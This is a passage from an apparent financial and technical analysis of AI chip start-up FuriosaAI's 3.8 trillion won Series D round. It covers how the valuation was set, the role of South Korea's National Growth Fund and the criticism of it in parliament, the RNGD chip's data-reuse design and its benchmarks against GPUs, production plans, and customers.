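| Post-money valuation, October 2026 | 2.9 billion | 3.8 trillion |
| New money in the Series D | 620 million | 820 billion |
| Pre-money valuation, October 2026 | 2.28 billion | 2.98 trillion |
| Rise in valuation | 3.9 times | 3.8 times |
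| Step-up in share price | 3.1 times | 3.0 times |
| Stake sold in the Series D | 21.4% | 21.6% |

The valuation rose by 2.8 trillion won. The new cash accounts for 820 billion won of that, or 29%, and the higher price of existing shares accounts for the rest.

The rise in valuation differs between won and dollars because of the exchange rate and some rounding. The won was about 3% stronger against the dollar in October 2026 than in July 2025, but it had moved much further in between. Wowtale's *Rebellions Raises $424M in Pre-IPO Round* (2026) used a rate of about 1,508 won to the dollar in March, compared with roughly 1,360 at the time of the bridge round. At the January 2026 rate, a valuation of 3.8 trillion won would have been $2.6 billion, and the reported rise would have been 3.5 times. The won figures are therefore the better guide to what investors thought of FuriosaAI.

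The step-up of about 3 assumes that FuriosaAI issued no other shares between the rounds and that the whole 820 billion won paid for new shares. Correcting either assumption would not change the figure much. If new shares for employees had increased the total by 5%, the step-up in won would be 2.8. Early investors also sometimes sell some of their shares in a late round, and that money goes to them instead of the company. If 100 billion won had gone to such sellers, the pre-money valuation would be 3.08 trillion won and the step-up 3.1.

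Meta offered about 1.2 trillion won for all of FuriosaAI in early 2025. The bridge investors bought 17% of the company after that offer, so the shares Meta would have bought made up 83% of it before the Series D. At the Series D price, those shares were worth about 2.5 trillion won, roughly double Meta's offer. However, shareholders had not yet been able to sell at that price, and they had taken another year and a half of risk.

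The amount FuriosaAI needed to raise may have pushed up its valuation. Before this round, it had raised about 340 billion won in total, according to Financial News. At the bridge round's valuation of 1 trillion won, investors putting in 820 billion won would have received 45% of the company. Founders and early investors seldom give up that much, because it leaves them with little control and little reward. If they were willing to give up 20–25%, a round of this size required a post-money valuation of 3.3–4.1 trillion won, and the actual valuation was in that range.

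This suggests that nobody had to calculate a value of 3 trillion won from forecasts of chip sales. Once the state fund and FuriosaAI agreed that mass production and a new chip required around 800 billion won, it would have been hard to raise that much at a much lower valuation. FuriosaAI still could not set the price freely, since investors could have refused or offered less money.

### When the investors fixed the price

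The first firm evidence of the price came on 20 June, when Financial News, citing KB Securities, put the pre-money valuation at about 3 trillion won and said the post-money figure would reach 3.8 trillion if the private money arrived. The figures announced in October match this almost exactly, since 3.8 trillion won less the 820 billion raised is 2.98 trillion.

FuriosaAI and the National Growth Fund had probably agreed on the price a few weeks before that. A committee can hardly approve a direct investment of 370 billion won without knowing roughly how much of the company the fund will get. The Export-Import Bank's investment in June also required a price, and investors in the same round normally pay the same price.

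January's estimate of 3 trillion won is less reliable, because it came from unnamed officials in an industry helping to sell the shares, who may have repeated the price the seller hoped for. It is also unclear whether the estimate included the new money. If it did, the pre-money valuation was about 2.3 trillion won in January and rose by roughly another third before June. Even in that case, most of the increase since July 2025 was already being discussed when the first mass-produced RNGD chips were just arriving.

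On 28 July ETNews published figures that do not fit the earlier ones, valuing FuriosaAI at 3.4 trillion won and its Korean rival Rebellions at about 3 trillion. If 3.4 trillion had been the pre-money valuation, FuriosaAI would have had to cut its price by 12% to complete the round. ETNews more likely confused the two companies, since Wowtale had valued Rebellions at 3.4 trillion won in March. Or it may have added only the 400 billion won of state money to the pre-money valuation of 3 trillion, leaving out the private half that had yet to arrive.

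Because the price was agreed by the end of May, later announcements cannot explain the rise. ZDNet Korea reported on 5 August that FuriosaAI would supply 8,800 RNGD cards to a data centre in Stockholm. In September the company opened a subsidiary in Singapore and expanded its cooperation with the Taiwanese computer maker Asus. None of this news was public when the state fund approved its investment. FuriosaAI may have told investors about some of the negotiations in private, so hopes of a large foreign order could have contributed to the rise, although a signed order could not have.

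The news from August and September could still have helped to fill the round. An investor who committed in October paid a price set in the spring but had several more months of evidence about the company. If the news had been bad, that investor could have withdrawn or asked for a discount. Because the news was mostly good, the price looked more attractive than it had in May. This may be why the foreign firms joined, and $2.9 billion could be somewhat less than investors would have paid if the round had been priced in October.

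The rise is therefore best explained by events between July 2025 and May 2026. During that time, FuriosaAI brought RNGD into mass production, the state decided to back the company, and investors became much more enthusiastic about inference chips. The company had not yet reported a year of substantial sales.

### A later listing

In January FuriosaAI was considering a listing as early as 2027 and had not chosen between South Korea and another market such as Nasdaq. A spokesperson told KoreaTechDesk that the company would not hurry and wanted to prove its value through technology and revenue first. Later in the first half of the year, KoreaTechDesk reported a planned date of 2027–2028. ETNews reported that by late July the company was aiming for the second half of 2028.

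Other Korean chip start-ups were also waiting to list. Rebellions, which had seemed likely to list in 2026, postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, and DeepX wanted to break even or at least increase its sales before starting the process. ETNews attributed the delays to the gap between the companies' sales and their valuations. FuriosaAI's new valuation was more than 650 times its 2025 sales of 5.7 billion won (roughly $4 million). Stock market investors might well have refused to pay the price that private investors had just paid, and FuriosaAI would then have had to list at a lower valuation.

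The delay is reasonable for the company, which now has enough money to wait, but it makes the investment harder for the Series D investors to justify. If they want a return of 25% a year, which is not unusual for such a risky company, FuriosaAI would have to be worth about 4.8 trillion won after one year. By October 2028, after two years, that rises to 5.9 trillion won ($4.5 billion), not counting any money it raises in the meantime.

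Waiting also prolongs the protection that preferred shares give, assuming the other Series D investors bought the same kind as the Export-Import Bank. If someone bought the company for 1.9 trillion won, half the current valuation, the Series D investors' 21.6% stake would bring them only 410 billion won. On the usual terms, they would instead take back the 820 billion they invested, leaving less for the founders and employees. Earlier investors have similar rights, which would complicate the division. The right to redeem the shares without a sale of the company is worth much less for now, because Korean law allows a company to pay for redemptions only out of profits, and FuriosaAI is still making losses.

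The listing was about two years away, so this protection was worth more to the Series D investors than it would have been just before a listing. The announced valuation of 3.8 trillion won therefore probably overstates the value of the whole company somewhat.

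## The National Growth Fund's $280 million

South Korea's National Growth Fund paid 370 billion won ($280 million) for just under a tenth of FuriosaAI. The fund serves the government's industrial policy and can accept a lower return than a commercial investor, so its money may have raised the share price for everyone in the Series D, by about 30% on a rough calculation. Without that increase, the shares would still have cost more than twice as much as in July 2025.

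### How the fund works

The National Growth Fund is a five-year programme of investments and loans worth 150 trillion won (about $113 billion). President Lee Jae Myung's government launched it in December 2025 to support industries such as chips, AI, batteries and biotechnology. Half of the money comes from government-guaranteed bonds and half from the private sector, according to the Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025). Newspim's *200조로 덩치 키우는 국민성장펀드* (2026) reported that the programme is due to grow to 200 trillion won.

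The guaranteed bonds finance the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, a separate fund at KDB that supplied all 370 billion won for FuriosaAI. Parliament first had to amend the law governing KDB and approve the guarantee, as Kim Ki-tae, the official who designed the programme, explained in The Asia Business Daily's *From Low-Interest Semiconductor Loans to a 150 Trillion Won Fund*. KDB contributes enough to cover the interest on the bonds, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025). If investment losses left the KDB fund unable to repay its bondholders, the government would have to repay them.

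Decisions pass through an investment deliberation committee and a fund management deliberation committee. A secretariat at KDB does the preparatory work. A third committee of officials and outside experts advises on strategy but has no vote on individual projects.

The programme supplies money in four ways. The examples below come from Digital Today and two reports on later approvals, *국민성장펀드, 원익로보틱스 1500억 지분투자* (도, 2026) and *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원* (도, 2026).

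| Method | Five-year plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase of shares | 15 trillion won | 370 billion won for FuriosaAI |
| Purchase of shares through other funds | 35 trillion won | 95 billion won for the games developer NX3 Games |
| Infrastructure | 50 trillion won | 500 billion won for two Smilegate data centres |
| Low-interest loans | 50 trillion won | 560 billion won over ten years for a chip-testing company's factories |

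The loans cost borrowers about 2% a year and typically run for seven to twelve years. If a project goes reasonably well, the state gets its money back with interest, but it earns no more if the project does better than that. When the state buys shares, it gains or loses with the company, and it first has to agree with the owners on what the company is worth. A loan requires no such agreement, so it would not have changed FuriosaAI's valuation. It would also have been hard to afford, because 2% interest on 370 billion won is 7.4 billion won a year and FuriosaAI's total sales in 2025 were 5.7 billion.

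Kim wanted direct stakes because under earlier policy funds, the government had given the money to private managers, who preferred quick, safe returns. Their investments averaged 5–6 billion won, far too little to bring an advanced chip into production. The regulator also made it cheaper for banks to join in by cutting the risk weight on qualifying policy funds from 400% to 100%. Under the usual 8% minimum capital requirement, a bank that invests 10 billion won needs 0.8 billion won of its own capital behind it instead of 3.2 billion.

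### From the minister's visit to the approval

FuriosaAI had political support before the fund existed. Lee Jae Myung visited the company as a presidential candidate in April 2025, three weeks after it turned down Meta, and said it "offers hope to the public in the field of AI", according to The Asia Business Daily's *300 Billion to Be Injected*. His trade and industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, came to FuriosaAI's offices on 11 February 2026 for a meeting on how AI chip companies could grow.

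By April 21, FuriosaAI had found about 400 billion won of demand from private investors in South Korea, and people in finance expected the state to add around 300 billion. The Asia Business Daily reported that the fund waits until a company has enough private money before investing. A source said the fund and KDB were considering providing nearly half of the total.

The fund had approved 2 trillion won for the AI sector by 12 May, when Financial Services Commission chairman Lee Eog-weon visited FuriosaAI, according to the commission's *FSC Chairman visits Furiosa AI headquarters and holds talks* (2026). On 28 May the fund's committee approved the 800 billion won plan for FuriosaAI, under which the fund and KDB would provide half the money.

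The state's contribution had grown by a third in five weeks. If the size expected in April was accurate, the whole round grew from 700 billion to 800 billion won over the same period, and the state supplied all of the increase. The committee cited FuriosaAI's lack of large sales so far as one reason for the state to invest.

The English version of the Financial News report confusingly lists 370 billion won from the fund, 400 billion won of "policy financing" that includes KDB's 30 billion, and 400 billion won of private money. These add up to 1.17 trillion won, but the fund's 370 billion is already part of the policy financing. Korean reports support this reading. 전 gave the fund's contribution as 370 billion won in a completed round of 820 billion won.

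### The fund's stakes in Rebellions and Upstage

FuriosaAI was the third company in which the fund bought shares directly, after its rival Rebellions and then Upstage, which develops language models. The figures for Rebellions come from The Investor and those for Upstage from The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Invests 560 Billion Won in 'Sovereign AI' Firm Upstage*. FuriosaAI's column shows the round as it closed in October.

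| Billion won | Rebellions (March) | Upstage (April) | FuriosaAI (May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Growth Fund | 250 | 100 | 370 |
| KDB | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Other investors | 340 | 430 | 420 |
| Total | 640 | 560 | 820 |
| Fund's share of the round | 39% | 18% | 45% |
| Fund and KDB together | 47% | 23% | 49% |

Press comparisons of the three companies often mix the fund's investments with total round sizes. For example, *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사* (유, 2026) lists the fund's 250 billion won for Rebellions beside the full 560 billion and 800 billion won rounds of the other two.

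Rebellions came first largely because its funding round finished earlier, according to a financial-sector source who told The Asia Business Daily that they did not think the company's technology was better. The state supplied about half of the money at both chip companies but less than a quarter at Upstage, so it does not match private investment at a fixed ratio. It seems to have been willing to provide a larger share of the funding for chip companies.

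None of the three mainly sells chatbots or AI agents. People in the industry told 유 that the fund prefers the models and chips that these services run on, because it thinks they will determine how competitive the country is in AI. The government also wants to depend less on Nvidia. A company with a popular chatbot can rent foreign chips but has no alternative if they become scarce or expensive.

At a seminar in May, Ha Keonhyeong of Shinhan Securities noted that only 33.8% of South Korean start-ups survive for five years, and argued that private money will not go into advanced industries unless the state shares the early risk, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Distinction Between Large and Small Companies Is Meaningless* (2026). The argument applies more to chip designers than to most software firms, because chip designers spend so much before their first large sale.

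The fund does not always favour Korean chips. In November it approved 216 billion won in shares and 1 trillion won in loans, together more than three times what it invested in FuriosaAI, for a Hyundai company that will buy about 20,000 GPUs, the kind of processor RNGD is meant to replace in inference. Hyundai wants the GPUs for self-driving cars and robots, where RNGD may not be able to replace them. The fund's investments can also benefit each other. Upstage, in which the state now owns shares as it does in FuriosaAI, already uses RNGD for its Daum search service.

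### Criticism in parliament

Opposition members questioned Lee Eog-weon about the fund at parliament's annual audit on 8 October 2026, three weeks before FuriosaAI announced the completed round. *국민성장펀드 투자심의 공정성 논란* (박, 2026) reports that the fund management committee had approved all 30 investments it reviewed. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party said the committee was in effect a rubber stamp. He also objected that members who stepped aside because of a conflict of interest could still join their colleagues for lunch or dinner around the meeting.

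The 100% approval rate is less damning if the secretariat rejects weak proposals first. When the fund launched, companies, ministries and local governments were already asking for about 153 trillion won for more than 100 projects, so it had many to choose from. The conflicts of interest are harder to dismiss. Lee replied that the fund had safeguards and promised to manage the money more carefully.

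Park also alleged favouritism towards FuriosaAI because the government had decided to invest its 370 billion won before all the private money was certain. Lee answered that most of it was in place, 이투데이's *국민성장펀드 심사ㆍ특혜 의혹 도마* (2026) reported. Some members of the investment committee had opposed the deal, but Lee said they did not speak for the committee. Song Eon-seog, from the same party as Park, asked for records of how the fund had dealt with objections to FuriosaAI and Upstage. Those records would be valuable evidence if any of the objections concerned the price.

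Park was right that some private money was still missing in May, and the final investor list suggests the gap was not trivial. In April, FuriosaAI reported about 400 billion won of private demand within South Korea. In October, Korean investors other than the Export-Import Bank, KDB and the fund supplied about 255 billion, and foreign firms supplied the other 145 billion. Either more than a third of the Korean demand disappeared, or FuriosaAI turned some of it down to make room for foreign shareholders.

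Another complaint was that taxpayers could lose money. Park cited the New Deal funds, an earlier state-backed scheme in which 8 of the 17 funds that had reached the end of their term lost money. The government bore 13.9 billion of the 20.5 billion won in losses. The policy money in FuriosaAI's 2021 round also came from a New Deal fund, and that stake has since risen greatly in value on paper.

In July an editorial, 전자신문's *AI반도체 3총사, 늦더라도 크게 가야* (2026), had warned that the valuations of South Korea's three leading AI chip start-ups were as much as 800 times their yearly sales. It wanted them to use their new money to increase production and sales before listing. (The newspaper is ETNews under its Korean name. The editorial put FuriosaAI at about 3 trillion won and Rebellions at 3.4 trillion, which supports the suspicion that its news story of the same day had swapped them.)

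### Did state money raise the price?

The state institutions' 420 billion won raised the valuation partly by simple addition, because a post-money valuation includes the money invested in the round. If they had stayed out and everyone else had paid the same price per share, FuriosaAI would have announced a valuation of about 3.4 trillion won instead of 3.8 trillion. The difference accounts for 15% of the increase since July 2025.

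It is harder to establish whether the state also raised the price per share. The best argument that it did not is that private and foreign investors bought into the same round. Everyone very likely paid the same price, though there is no direct proof because FuriosaAI published one valuation for the whole round and no price per share. A discount for private investors would have been unusual and an obvious target for Park and Song.

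The type of share also matters, because an investor with better protection gets more for the same price. The fund bought redeemable convertible preferred shares in Rebellions, and investors in FuriosaAI's earlier rounds, including KDB, bought the same type. The fund probably bought them in FuriosaAI too. If so, the state and the private investors paid the same price for much the same shares.

But private investors may have accepted the price because the state was also investing. The Asia Business Daily's *Growth Momentum Fueled by the National Growth Fund* described a "K-certification" effect at Rebellions, whose government backing helped attract foreign capital. At the May seminar, Lee Byungyoon of the Korea Institute of Finance argued that state money draws in private investors instead of crowding them out.

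This would not mean they overpaid. For example, if the state's 400 billion won raised FuriosaAI's chance of surviving until a listing from 50% to 60%, the shares would be worth a fifth more to any buyer, including one with no interest in South Korean industrial policy.

Lee Byungyoon answered the worry that the fund was overheating valuations by saying that the rush into AI was worldwide, with global venture investment up 31% in 2025 to $512 billion. This answer is weaker, because the fund can still push South Korean valuations higher than the worldwide boom would alone.

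The timing does not settle the matter either. January's estimate of 3 trillion won came before the minister's visit and before the fund had bought shares in any company. But the government had launched the fund in December with chips and AI among its targets, so FuriosaAI and its advisers could reasonably have expected state money when they first considered a price.

The fund was not under unusual pressure to spend when it agreed to the deal, either. By the end of May it had approved 12.5 trillion won, exactly on pace for its 30 trillion won target for the year. The pressure may be greater in 2027, when it plans to supply 40 trillion. 이데일리's *내년 40조 푸는 국민성장펀드* (2026) warned of difficulty in finding enough profitable investments. In May, the fund was in a weak negotiating position because it wanted a Korean maker of inference chips and had very few to choose from.

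The size of a possible premium depends on the returns that investors require. Suppose they expect shares to be worth 156 won in two years, around the planned listing. A commercial investor who wants 25% a year can pay 100 won for them today, while a state fund that accepts 10% can pay 129 won. If the fund had set FuriosaAI's price this way and the other investors had accepted it, the commercial pre-money valuation would have been about 2.3 trillion won instead of 2.98 trillion. At that valuation, the share price would have risen 2.3-fold since July 2025 instead of threefold.

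The fund's required return is not public, and the estimate depends heavily on how long investors expect to wait. Over five years, the same difference in returns would let the fund pay nearly twice as much as a commercial investor. But the private investors knew the price and were free to stay out, and they still invested about 400 billion won. They might have accepted a 10% or 20% premium for the security of having the state as a fellow shareholder, though they are much less likely to have knowingly paid double.

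## The RNGD chip, from LG's trial to mass production

State money explains only part of the rise in FuriosaAI's share price. RNGD also went into mass production in January 2026, which removed one of the main risks of investing in the company and could plausibly have raised the share price by about half on its own. The chip itself hardly changed between July 2025 and May 2026, so improvements to it do not explain the rise. FuriosaAI had published the design in 2024, and LG finished testing the chip just before the July 2025 round closed.

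### How RNGD reuses data

FuriosaAI calls RNGD's design the Tensor Contraction Processor. Moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic, so the design reuses each piece of data as much as possible once it is on the chip. *TCP*, the company's technical paper (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024), explains how.

A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions. A contraction multiplies matching numbers in two tensors and adds up the products. The most familiar example is multiplying two matrices. Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of contractions.

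Most AI accelerators have circuits that multiply fixed-size blocks of numbers. If the blocks are small, the chip has to fetch the same numbers many times. If they are large, part of the circuit sits idle whenever the data does not fill a block, which happens often in inference because the number of users and the length of their requests keep changing.

RNGD has 512 small units, called slices, which software can run separately or combine into larger ones. Each slice has half a megabyte of fast memory next to its arithmetic circuits. Together the slices hold 256 MB and can read it at 384 TB/s, 256 times the speed of the card's HBM.

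Kim and colleagues give an example from "attention", the step in which a model compares each token of a text with the others. The text has 256 tokens, each with a "query" and a "key", which are both lists of 128 numbers. The chip must combine every query with every key. Sixteen slices share the work, and each stores 16 queries and 16 keys.

1. A slice reads one query from its memory.
2. It sends the query to eight arithmetic units, each with a different key, and gets eight results at once.
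3. It keeps the query in a small buffer and combines it with its other eight keys.
4. It passes the query to the next slice, which combines it with 16 more keys, and so on through all 16 slices.

One read then produces 256 results. This saves reads from the chip's own memory, which uses much less energy than HBM. RNGD reduces HBM traffic mainly by keeping each step's result on the chip until the next step uses it. The software plans each result's layout in advance so the chip doesn't have to rearrange it.

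RNGD still has to make the largest transfer, fetching the model's weights from HBM for every token it generates. At 8-bit precision, even a model with 7 billion weights takes up 7 GB, about 27 times the memory on the chip. Data reuse mostly helps by reducing the power that the rest of the chip needs.

Kim and colleagues also compared RNGD with Nvidia's published results for the H100. Both chips ran Llama 2 7B for 32 users at once, with prompts and answers of about 2,000 tokens each. The H100 produced 2,230 tokens a second and RNGD produced 1,293, but RNGD produced 2.7 times as many per watt of rated power. That calculation used RNGD's old rating of 150 watts. At the current rating of 180 watts, the ratio falls to 2.25.

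Most of that advantage comes from memory bandwidth. RNGD has 1.74 times as much bandwidth per watt as the H100, and in this test produced 1.3 times as many tokens for each unit of bandwidth. Together, these give about 2.25 times as many tokens per watt. The real figure may be lower, because Kim and colleagues could not measure the GPUs' actual power use, and a chip waiting for memory often uses less than its rated maximum.

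### Two comparisons with GPUs

FuriosaAI has relied on two other results to sell RNGD. The first is from LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, which tested the chip with its own language model, EXAONE. The second is FuriosaAI's newer claim about how many users it can serve per kilowatt, which Peddie (2026) examined in *FuriosaAI raises $620 million for RNGD*.

| | LG's trial (July 2025) | FuriosaAI's claim (October 2026) |
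|---|---|---|
| Compared with | An unnamed GPU system | Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 |
| Result | 2.25 times the performance per watt | Equal throughput per card, twice the users per kilowatt |
| Number of cards | Four RNGD cards in the published speed test, number of GPUs not published | The same number of each, not published |
| Model | EXAONE 3.5, with 7.8 billion and 32 billion weights | Not published |
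| Required speed | Not published | Not published |
| Who measured | LG AI Research, with FuriosaAI tuning the software | FuriosaAI |

LG's validation took about eight months, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG EXAONE Adopts FuriosaAI Chip, Signals Shift from GPU*. LG ran the hardware in its own data centre and concluded that RNGD met its speed requirements. This makes the trial better evidence than a test in FuriosaAI's laboratory, although LG and FuriosaAI were also planning to jointly offer RNGD servers to business customers.

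The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account. FuriosaAI reported that four cards serving a single user ran the 32-billion-weight model at 60 tokens a second with a 4,000-token window, and at 50 with a 32,000-token window. Both speeds are much faster than people read. But operators make money by serving many users at once, and FuriosaAI did not publish how many users its comparison with GPUs involved.

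FuriosaAI also announced that a rack of RNGD servers produced 3.75 times as many tokens as a GPU rack with the same power supply. The company later gave a figure of 3.5 times in *LG CNS deploys RNGD for cloud inference*. Both figures are well above 2.25, probably because the GPU rack didn't use all its available power. TechRadar's *Korean startup backed by LG unveils AI server* compared five RNGD servers in a 15-kilowatt rack with a single Nvidia server containing eight H100s, which needs just over 10 kilowatts.

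If LG's comparison used the same layout, each RNGD server produced 75% as many tokens as the GPU server on a third of the power. The GPU server would have used about 9 kilowatts, which is consistent with the H100 but doesn't rule out an older GPU. In a rack that suited the GPU servers better, RNGD's advantage would fall to about 2.25 times.

Nvidia's 2026 systems are much harder to beat. The Vera Rubin NVL72 produces ten times as many tokens as its Blackwell predecessor at the same power, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026). If Blackwell is at least as efficient as the GPU in LG's trial, the new system would produce more than four times as many tokens per watt as RNGD.

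That comparison is probably too harsh, because a tenfold gain likely comes from a workload that suits the new system well. The NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack of 72 linked GPUs, and a company that wants to run a 32-billion-parameter model in an ordinary server room would not buy one. But large cloud companies would, and RNGD's efficiency is unlikely to impress them. Nvidia has also begun producing the Groq 3 LPX, a rack designed specifically for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

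FuriosaAI's newer claim compares RNGD with a more suitable rival, the RTX PRO 6000, a single card from 2025 that also fits in an air-cooled server. Peddie advised customers to treat this as a vendor's claim until independent tests confirm it. Much of the claimed advantage comes from the power ratings of the two servers, 6.5 kilowatts with Nvidia's cards and 3 with FuriosaAI's. If the two cards have equal throughput, that difference alone means RNGD produces 2.2 times as much per kilowatt.

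The claim therefore depends on equal throughput. That is plausible for small models, because the Nvidia card's memory is only about a fifth faster than RNGD's. But the Nvidia card has 96 GB of memory, twice as much as RNGD, so it can hold larger models and more long conversations at once. Customers who process long documents might well find it faster.

Nvidia doubled the list price of the RTX PRO 6000 to $16,000 in August 2026 (Nasir, 2026, *Nvidia doubles RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell's MSRP to a staggering $16,000*). That probably helped FuriosaAI more than RNGD's efficiency does. By FuriosaAI's own figures, choosing RNGD saves about 440 watts per card. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that saves roughly $1,900 over five years of constant use, less than a quarter of the Nvidia card's price increase of about $8,000. Lower power use is worth much more to an operator who cannot get a bigger grid connection.

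LG's result may explain a small part of the rise in FuriosaAI's valuation. The July 2025 price largely predated the end of LG's trial, so the Series D price was the first to reflect the result fully. But LG was not yet using RNGD in production when FuriosaAI announced the result, as Converge Digest's *LG AI Research validates FuriosaAI's accelerator* noted. The claim about users per kilowatt came after investors had agreed on the Series D price.

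### From samples to 20,000 cards

FuriosaAI brought RNGD to market later than planned. Kim and colleagues expected sales to begin in August 2024. When the company unveiled the chip that month, it was supplying samples and expected wider availability in early 2025, according to Harold (2024), in *FuriosaAI goes Renegade with RNGD at Hot Chips 2024*. Customers began testing samples that autumn, but mass production started only in January 2026, about 17 months after the sales date in Kim and colleagues' paper. The chip was already behind schedule when investors bought shares in the July 2025 round.

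TSMC is making enough chips for 20,000 RNGD cards in 2026, and FuriosaAI has secured the memory and factory capacity for more than 40,000 in 2027, according to *FuriosaAI Series D* (Dina, 2026). In July, *퓨리오사AI, NPU 내년 '4만장' 2배 증산…엔비디아 독점에 도전* (이, 2026) reported a plan for 40,000–50,000 cards in 2027.

These are small numbers for the industry. The 20,000 cards have about as much memory bandwidth as 9,000 H100s, and at full power they would use 3.6 megawatts. A standard wafer has room for about 85 chips of RNGD's size, so TSMC needs to process perhaps 300–500 wafers to make 20,000 good ones, depending on how many are faulty. The design includes one spare slice for every 64, so a single faulty slice need not ruin a chip.

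Memory is probably harder to get than wafers. Each card needs two stacks of HBM3, so FuriosaAI needs 40,000 stacks in 2026 and more than 80,000 in 2027, during an industry-wide shortage. As a small customer, it is in a much better position if it has already secured that supply.

Investors care about volume production because a start-up with working samples can still fail to deliver. The factory may produce too many faulty chips, or a design flaw may appear only after months of heavy use. Fixing such a flaw can take many months, during which the company keeps paying its engineers and rivals release faster products. A FuriosaAI official said that many chip companies had developed good technology and still failed to expand in the market.

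Suppose FuriosaAI's shares will be worth 100 won if it can produce RNGD reliably and nothing if it can't. An investor who puts the chance of success at 60% should pay up to 60 won, ignoring the time spent waiting. If the chance rises to 90% once chips are arriving from the factory, the same investor should pay up to 90 won. That maximum rises by half even though the investor's forecast of sales after a successful launch hasn't changed.

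Production alone could explain the threefold increase in FuriosaAI's share price only if investors in the July 2025 round had put the chance of success at about 30%. That seems too pessimistic for a chip that customers were already testing, even if it was behind schedule. Production more plausibly explains a rise of about 50%, and perhaps somewhat more if the investors who agreed to the price in February 2025 were worried about the delays.

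Mass production had been under way for about four months when FuriosaAI and the National Growth Fund agreed on the Series D price. By then investors could check whether TSMC was delivering good chips, but not whether FuriosaAI would sell all 20,000 cards, even though LG and Samsung SDS were becoming customers. If demand disappoints, higher production only increases the company's losses.

### The third-generation chip

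FuriosaAI will spend part of the Series D money on its next chip, which it is developing with Broadcom, an American company that makes networking chips and helps other companies build AI accelerators. According to one source, the chip is called Stork.

| | RNGD | Third generation |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 5 nanometres | 2 nanometres for the main computing chip |
| Construction | One processor chip beside its memory | Several chips in one package |
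| Memory | HBM3 | HBM4 or HBM4E |
| Links between processors | PCIe, the standard connection inside servers | Broadcom's Ethernet and PCIe technology |
| First samples | Autumn 2024 | First half of 2028 |

The links matter most for very large models. A model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 GB of memory at 8-bit precision, so it would need at least 21 RNGD cards in three servers. The cards would have to exchange results after nearly every step of the calculation. RNGD can send data to another card at up to 64 GB/s, less than a twentieth as fast as it reads its own memory, so the cards would spend much of their time waiting for data. Nvidia solves this problem with NVLink, its own fast connection between GPUs.

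FuriosaAI wants to use Broadcom's technology for the same purpose. FuriosaAI (2026) described a network in which every chip can exchange data with every other. This suits "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model that may be on different chips. The company plans to connect thousands of servers with Broadcom's switches. If it succeeds, it could sell to the large cloud companies that have little use for RNGD.

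The third-generation chip will come late, however. RNGD took about 15 months to get from customer samples to mass production. If the new chip takes as long, volume production will begin between the spring and autumn of 2029. FuriosaAI hopes to go public in the second half of 2028, when it would have samples of the new chip but little or no revenue from it. RNGD would have to provide most of the company's sales until some time after the listing, even though Nvidia's 2026 chips already use HBM4.

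The new chip will also be expensive. In July 이 reported that FuriosaAI was preparing a research and development plan of around a trillion won or more, including money from the National Growth Fund, and that much of it would go to the new chip. A trillion won is about $760 million at the Series D exchange rate. The round raised 820 billion won, but that money also has to pay for RNGD production and software. Unless RNGD becomes profitable quickly, FuriosaAI will probably need to borrow or sell more shares before the new chip earns anything.

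FuriosaAI announced the partnership on 27 May 2026, the day before the National Growth Fund's committee approved its investment. The committee presumably knew about the plan, so the Series D price probably included some value for the third-generation chip. Broadcom's involvement makes the project more credible, because FuriosaAI has not previously solved the difficult problems of packaging several chips together and connecting thousands of them. But even samples of the chip were still about two years away.

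### Software written for Nvidia

Developers have spent nearly two decades writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Most AI developers now write in PyTorch, a more general tool, but PyTorch relies on many small programs called kernels, which specialists have tuned for Nvidia's chips. A company that switches to another accelerator needs replacements for those kernels, and a new model may run slowly or not at all until someone writes them.

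An analyst quoted by TechTarget did not think RNGD was a threat to Nvidia, but said it "seems to have scored in its niche area". TechTarget also reported that competition was more diverse in inference than in training. Inference is an easier place to start because a customer may need only a few models, and FuriosaAI can prepare those in advance. The company already offers ready-made versions of popular models, including EXAONE 4.0.

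For other models, FuriosaAI relies on a compiler, a program that translates PyTorch code into instructions for RNGD. It breaks a model into basic operations, groups those that can share data, and estimates how much time and energy different arrangements would need. The compiler can make good estimates because RNGD follows a fixed schedule. GPUs assign resources while a program runs, which makes their performance harder to predict, as FuriosaAI's *Tensor Contraction Processor* explains.

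FuriosaAI also provides a replacement for vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The replacement accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so a company's chatbot can use an RNGD server with few changes to its code. Developers who need more speed can program the chip directly. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that the compiler may produce poor code for a completely new operation, and that customers with very large installations may find it worth tuning their models by hand.

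FuriosaAI's claim that developers can deploy new models "in days rather than months" is hard to judge from LG's experience. LG's product lead, Kijeong Jeon, called the integration surprisingly straightforward. However, the trial took about eight months, and FuriosaAI's engineers worked with LG to get three generations of EXAONE running on up to eight cards. Much of that time may have gone into testing, and the software has improved since. But FuriosaAI can't give every small customer that much help, so its sales will depend partly on how well the compiler works for customers on their own.

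## Customers, orders and sales in 2026

By October 2026, three customers were using RNGD in live services, but investors had settled the Series D price before any of those services became public. Past sales can't have justified the price either, because FuriosaAI's revenue in 2025 was only 5.7 billion won (about $4 million). The largest deal since then, a plan to put 8,800 cards in a Stockholm data centre, does not yet appear to be a binding order.

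The table separates what was public on 28 May 2026, when the National Growth Fund's committee approved its investment, from what came later.

| Customer | Public before the approval | Public afterwards | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | Trial completed, July 2025 | Commercial use, September | Live service |
| Samsung SDS | Plan for a rental service, April 2026 | Launch, 20 July | Live service |
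| Upstage, for Daum | Memorandum, June 2025 | Service running, 15 July | Live service |
| I/ONX, for Stockholm | – | Plan for 8,800 cards, 4 August | Planned for 2027 |
| Okestro | – | Partnership, 18 September | Customer trials to come |

### Three live services

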